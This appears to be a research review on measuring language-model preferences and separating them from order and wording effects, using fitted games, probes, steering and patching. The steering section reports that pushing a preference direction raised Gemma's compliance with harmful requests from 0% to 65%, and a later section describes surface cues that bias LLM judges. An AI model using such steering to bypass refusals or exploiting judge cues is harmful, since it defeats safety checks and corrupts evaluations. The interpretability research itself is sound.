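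Abels and colleagues first compared the games with 15 tests in which models chose how to divide money or whether to fund an environmental cause. Ten of the tests were already established, and the researchers designed the other five. With no instructions about what to value, the models gave their own and the partner's earnings roughly equal weight in the tests. In every game, the weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games than in the tests.

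The difference appeared in behaviour too. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves in the final round than the preferences from the tests predicted. Poor planning can't explain this, since there were no later rounds to plan for. The word "player" and the rules of a game may make self-interested choices more likely, which would be a prompt default. Alternatively, the models' utilities may differ between the two settings.

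The researchers also instructed the models to value particular outcomes. The preferences estimated from the games broadly matched these instructions, but more closely in some games than in others. For models instructed to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment averaged 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss and 0.42 in the game about a shared resource. A weight of 1 would match the instruction perfectly.

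### What better prediction can show

Fitting preferences and decision errors together predicted choices in game scenarios not used in the fit better than fixing the preferences at their instructed values, even when the decision errors could still vary. It also predicted them better than fitting preferences while assuming that the model planned almost perfectly. The added terms therefore capture regular features of the choices, not just noise.

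However, predicting new choices tests the combined effect of the equation's terms and does not show how much each one contributes. Suppose one fit gives the better action a value advantage of 1 and includes a repetition bias of 1, while another gives it an advantage of 2 and has no bias. Both fits make the same prediction when the better action is also the repeated one.

| Previous action | Better action chosen, advantage 1 and bias 1 | Better action chosen, advantage 2 and no bias |
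|---|---|---|
| The better one | 88% | 88% |
| The worse one | 50% | 88% |

If the better action was always the previous one, the two fits would predict every choice equally well, including held-out choices. Rounds in which the previous action was worse distinguish the fits, so held-out data help to identify a default only when they include such rounds.

Even then, prediction can't distinguish a utility from a default that grows with the stakes. If a model were drawn to any action whose description mentions an environmental benefit, in proportion to that benefit, this pull would be counted as part of the environmental weight in all three games. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so their data can't show how much depends on the wording.

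Their transfer results have a similar limit. A fit from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as the assumption that the model followed its instructions perfectly. But the researchers transferred the estimated decision errors along with the preferences, so the results show that the combination carries over. Some of the predictive accuracy may come from stable habits.

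The priors in this study favour careful planning and few lapses, so behaviour that several explanations fit equally well tends to be attributed to preferences. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and decision-making jointly does not establish a unique way to separate them. This is a practical case of a general limit, which is that a policy can be divided into a reward and a planner in more than one way.

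In a simpler experiment, Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or software systems, each described by four attributes such as safety and durability. A regression on earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, but the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice matched the one the model named as most important only 61% of the time. We can't tell from the regression's accuracy whether the model's explanation is wrong or the regression found weights that differ from the model's but predict almost the same choices.

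## Do the model's internal states separate utility from default?

The methods described so far use only a model's prompts and answers. With an open-weight model, researchers can also read and change the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the answer. The final logits show only the sum of the utility difference and the default, but an earlier step might represent them separately.

### Probes and steering

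A language model processes each token in a series of layers. At every layer, the token has a list of numbers called its activations. In Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, the list has 5,376 numbers. Each layer adds its results to these numbers, and the model computes the logits from the last layer's activations.

A probe is a simple predictor trained on these lists. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results:

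score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + constant

Researchers choose the probe's weights to best predict a known quantity, such as a task's fitted utility, and then test the probe on new prompts. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the choice. The probe's weights define a direction, and researchers add a multiple of it to the activations partway through the model's computation. If this changes the choice much more than adding a random vector of the same size does, the probe's direction can influence the choice.

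### Preference probes on Gemma-3-27B

Gilg and colleagues had Gemma choose which of two tasks to carry out, from a pool of 6,000 that included everyday requests, maths problems and harmful requests. They randomised the order of each pair and fitted Thurstone's model to the choices. Then they gave Gemma one task at a time and trained a probe to predict the task's utility from the activations at the token that closes the user's message.

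On new tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87, and at 0.83 when the probe was trained without any tasks on the same topic. For the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-encoding model was less accurate, which suggests that the original probes used more than a description of the task.

The team then changed Gemma's preferences through the prompt and checked whether the scores followed.

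| Change to the prompt | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" | Correlation between changes in score and in choices, for tasks about cheese | 0.95 |
| The same, with cheese in an unrelated kind of task, such as a maths problem | The same correlation | 0.86 |
| One sentence of a ten-sentence biography | Matching task ranked first of 50 | 36 of 40 comparisons |
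| An evil character instead of the usual assistant | Score of harmful tasks minus that of harmless ones | From −4.52 to 1.15 |

The last result is less general than the others. The sign reversed only when the prompt already included a reply carrying out the task. At the end of the user's message, or in Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank but didn't reverse.

A probe trained on the assistant also predicted the utilities of six other characters better than the assistant's own utilities did. For the evil character, the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.24 with the character's utilities, while the assistant's utilities had a correlation of −0.15. However, probes remained biased towards the character they were trained on. When the team applied a probe trained on one character to another's activations, its scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with the first character's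 utilities and only 0.43 with the second's. Transfer failed almost completely between the ordinary Qwen model and a copy the team had trained to be sadistic.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends on the character the model is playing, so probes and steering may work less well when the model isn't playing the default assistant.

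### What the probe's score contains

When the probe reads a single task, there is no first or second slot, so its score can't contain the order effect of a particular pair. Order effects could still have distorted the utilities used to train the probe. Random ordering stops these effects from favouring particular tasks, but the effects still shrink small utility differences more than large ones, as in order-averaging. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking tasks than for measuring utility differences in log-odds.

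Item defaults are a bigger problem, because the probe learns to predict apparent utility, which includes them. In the earlier example, the river's recovery had a utility of −0.5 and gained 1.5 from its vivid wording. A probe that predicted apparent utility perfectly would give it a score of 1. Testing the probe on new tasks wouldn't reveal the error if their fitted utilities also included the effect of vivid wording, but comparing its scores for different wordings of the same item could.

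Changing the prompt rules out the explanation that a task's score reflects only an item default that is the same under every prompt. Such a default cancels when we subtract the task's score under "You hate cheese" from its score under "You adore cheese". Some part of the score must therefore change with the model's choices, but this part could be a utility or a prompt default.

Gilg and colleagues call what they found an evaluative representation, meaning a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. This definition doesn't require the evaluation to be stable. A score that follows both the assistant and the evil character tracks what the model currently tends to choose, but doesn't show whether any values persist across characters. The team looked for a common set of preferences underlying the characters and found no clear sign of one.

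### Steering a choice between tasks

In the steering experiment, Gilg and colleagues took 150 pairs of tasks, in both orders, and added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task (the steered task) while subtracting it from the tokens of the other. As the steering strength rose from −6% to 6% of the activations' average size, the share of choices for the steered task rose from about 1% to about 99%, a change of roughly 9.2 in log-odds. Steering with a random direction had no effect.

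Each task appeared equally often in each slot, so changing only the order effect would have left the steered task at about 50%. Steering must therefore have changed something tied to the task itself, but the pooled figure doesn't show whether the order effect also changed. If two tasks had equal utility and the order effect were 2, steering would have to add about 5.9 to the log-odds of choosing the steered task for it to be chosen 99% of the time.

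Steering may have changed the task's utility, an item default or how much the task stands out in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues say they can't rule out every explanation based on salience. The direction also affects behavior outside comparisons. At a strength of 5%, steering every token raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, while steering the other way made it refuse some harmless requests. A general willingness to carry out a task would explain both these results and the pairwise choices.

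Two further results limit the conclusion. When the team removed the direction from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same, so the model can evidently choose without it. In Qwen, steering shifted choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, even though the probe was more accurate in Qwen. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs, but it shows that a probe can be accurate without providing a way to control choices.

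### Activations before and after the answer

Chetvergov and colleagues compared ratings, choices and free answers in their STONIC study, and also trained probes at different points in the response. The table gives median results for models trained to follow instructions. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each possible answer, so guessing gives 50%.

| What the probe predicted | Measure | End of the prompt | Average over the answer |
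|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of one response | Rank correlation | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Choice between two prepared responses | Balanced accuracy | 72.5% | 77.2% |
| Choice between the model's own answer and a prepared one | Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 63.5% |

The activations used for the last column already contain the model's answer, so the higher figures there aren't evidence of a stronger preference signal. Only the figures from the end of the prompt could reflect a preference that exists before the answer. At that point, the median probe did no better than guessing on choices involving the model's own answer, possibly because models rejected their own answers so rarely that the probe had few examples to learn from.

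Probes for ratings also worked on situations from other sources, but probes for choices did slightly worse there than a baseline with shuffled labels. This doesn't rule out a shared representation of utility, because a probe trained on the final choice has to predict the combined effect of both options and their order. The probes that did transfer, including those Gilg and colleagues tested across topics, predicted the value of one item at a time. Chetvergov and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows only that information is present, not that it caused the decision.

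### Choices between earlier and later rewards

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, combined probes and steering with a detailed study of order effects. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts also gave a deadline by which the money had to arrive. Without a deadline, the models chose the later reward this often:

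| Model | Later reward listed second | Later reward listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the last two models as showing pure order bias, but Haiku probably also leaned towards the later reward. It chose the second option in all 48 prompts where that was the later reward, but in only 37 of 48 where it was the earlier one. A pure order effect would give the same share in both. For Sonnet, the corresponding counts are 45 and 40, which could easily differ by chance.

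The internal experiments focused on the small Qwen model. Activation patching and other methods pointed to layers 17 to 35. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the choice changes. Without a deadline, the effects were weaker and came mostly from attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens.

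Probes distinguished short-term from long-term prompts best in layer 26, with 99.2% accuracy, but steering worked best in layers 19 to 22. In layer 22, steering multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4, a change of 1.22 in log-odds. This is the change in the total log-odds, so it doesn't show how much was in the utility difference and how much in the default. A probe for something unrelated, the number of errors in a chain of arithmetic, also reached about 95% accuracy in many of the same layers, so those layers do more than represent preferences about time.

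When the money had to arrive within one, two or five years, only the six-month option met the deadline. Qwen still chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice changed with the order of the options in at least 94% of pairs, compared with 8% without a deadline. Patching between prompts with deadlines could therefore identify components that carry an order effect, unless the analysis treats the two orders separately.

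### A test with two interventions

Stronger evidence would come from two interventions on the same model, one that changes only the utility difference and one that changes only the defaults. In the river example, the trees have a utility of 0, the river has a utility of −0.5, vivid wording adds 1.5 to the river's log-odds, and the order effect is 2. The table uses this example to show what to look for, and gives the log-odds of choosing the river.

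| Intervention | Vivid, first | Vivid, second | Plain, first | Plain, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Raise the river's utility by 1 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Remove the utility difference | 3.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −2 |
| Remove the order effect | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Remove the pull of vivid wording | 1.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |

A change in utility moves the log-odds by the same amount in all four combinations of order and wording. Removing the order effect closes the gap between first and second position, and removing the wording effect closes the gap between vivid and plain wording. Raising the utility should also add the same amount to the log-odds under the bare question, the news article and the Reddit post, unless the prompts also change the scale. Researchers should measure these changes in log-odds, not probabilities.

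Raising the log-odds equally in every column is the easiest part to achieve, but it isn't enough to show that a direction carries the utilities. Adding 1 to the logit of whichever label belongs to the river would have the same effect without involving anything the model represents about rivers, and so would a stronger bias towards the word "river" if both wordings contain it. Removing the utility difference is a harder test. If a direction carries the utilities, deleting it should bring the order- and wording-corrected log-odds close to zero for every pair and leave the defaults in place. The direction that Gilg and colleagues found doesn't pass, since deleting it changed almost none of Gemma's choices. Other directions may carry the same information, in which case researchers would have to remove them together.

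### Experiments on the default

Work on models that judge answers comes closest to changing a default alone. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven surface cues, including extra length, a claim that GPT-4 wrote the answer, and a note that most reviewers liked it. They compared a judge's activations for the same answer with and without a cue, and used the differences to find a direction for each type of bias. Adding this direction to the activations reproduced the biased scores on answers without the cue, and subtracting it restored the original scores on answers with the cue. Random directions of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect.

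Like paired wordings, this design assumes that the cue doesn't change the quality of the answer. Human raters confirmed this for the two cues that involved rewriting the prose. The researchers limited the steering strength so that the judge's ranking of the answers stayed at least as stable as it did after a comparable change to the text. The ranking is therefore stable partly because of how they chose the strength, and the differences between the scores could still have changed. The judges scored one answer at a time, so the experiment doesn't test for order effects.

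Order effects may be harder to isolate. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) steered models as they wrote multiple-choice questions and changed the position of the correct answer. Sometimes only the position changed, but steering could also change the meaning of the question. An intervention like this can't be relied on to hold the utilities fixed, because it could change the options themselves.

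Gilg and colleagues looked for information about the slot in Gemma's pairwise choices. They copied activations from the end of a prompt into one with the same tasks in reverse order. This flipped the choice about 84% of the time in a test with 200 prompts. Renaming the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2 lowered the rate only to about 75%, but replacing both tasks with unrelated ones lowered it to about 31%. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the activations contain one signal for a slot and another for a particular task.

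The slot signal could come from a preference for the task in that slot rather than from an order effect. A model that prefers the second task must choose the second slot, so it would carry the same signal as a model that always favours that slot. Copying activations from prompts with two identical tasks would be a better test, because any consistent signal for one slot would have to come from a default. But models' defaults for identical tasks can differ from their defaults for other pairs, so researchers would also need to check that removing this signal reduces the order effect when the tasks differ.
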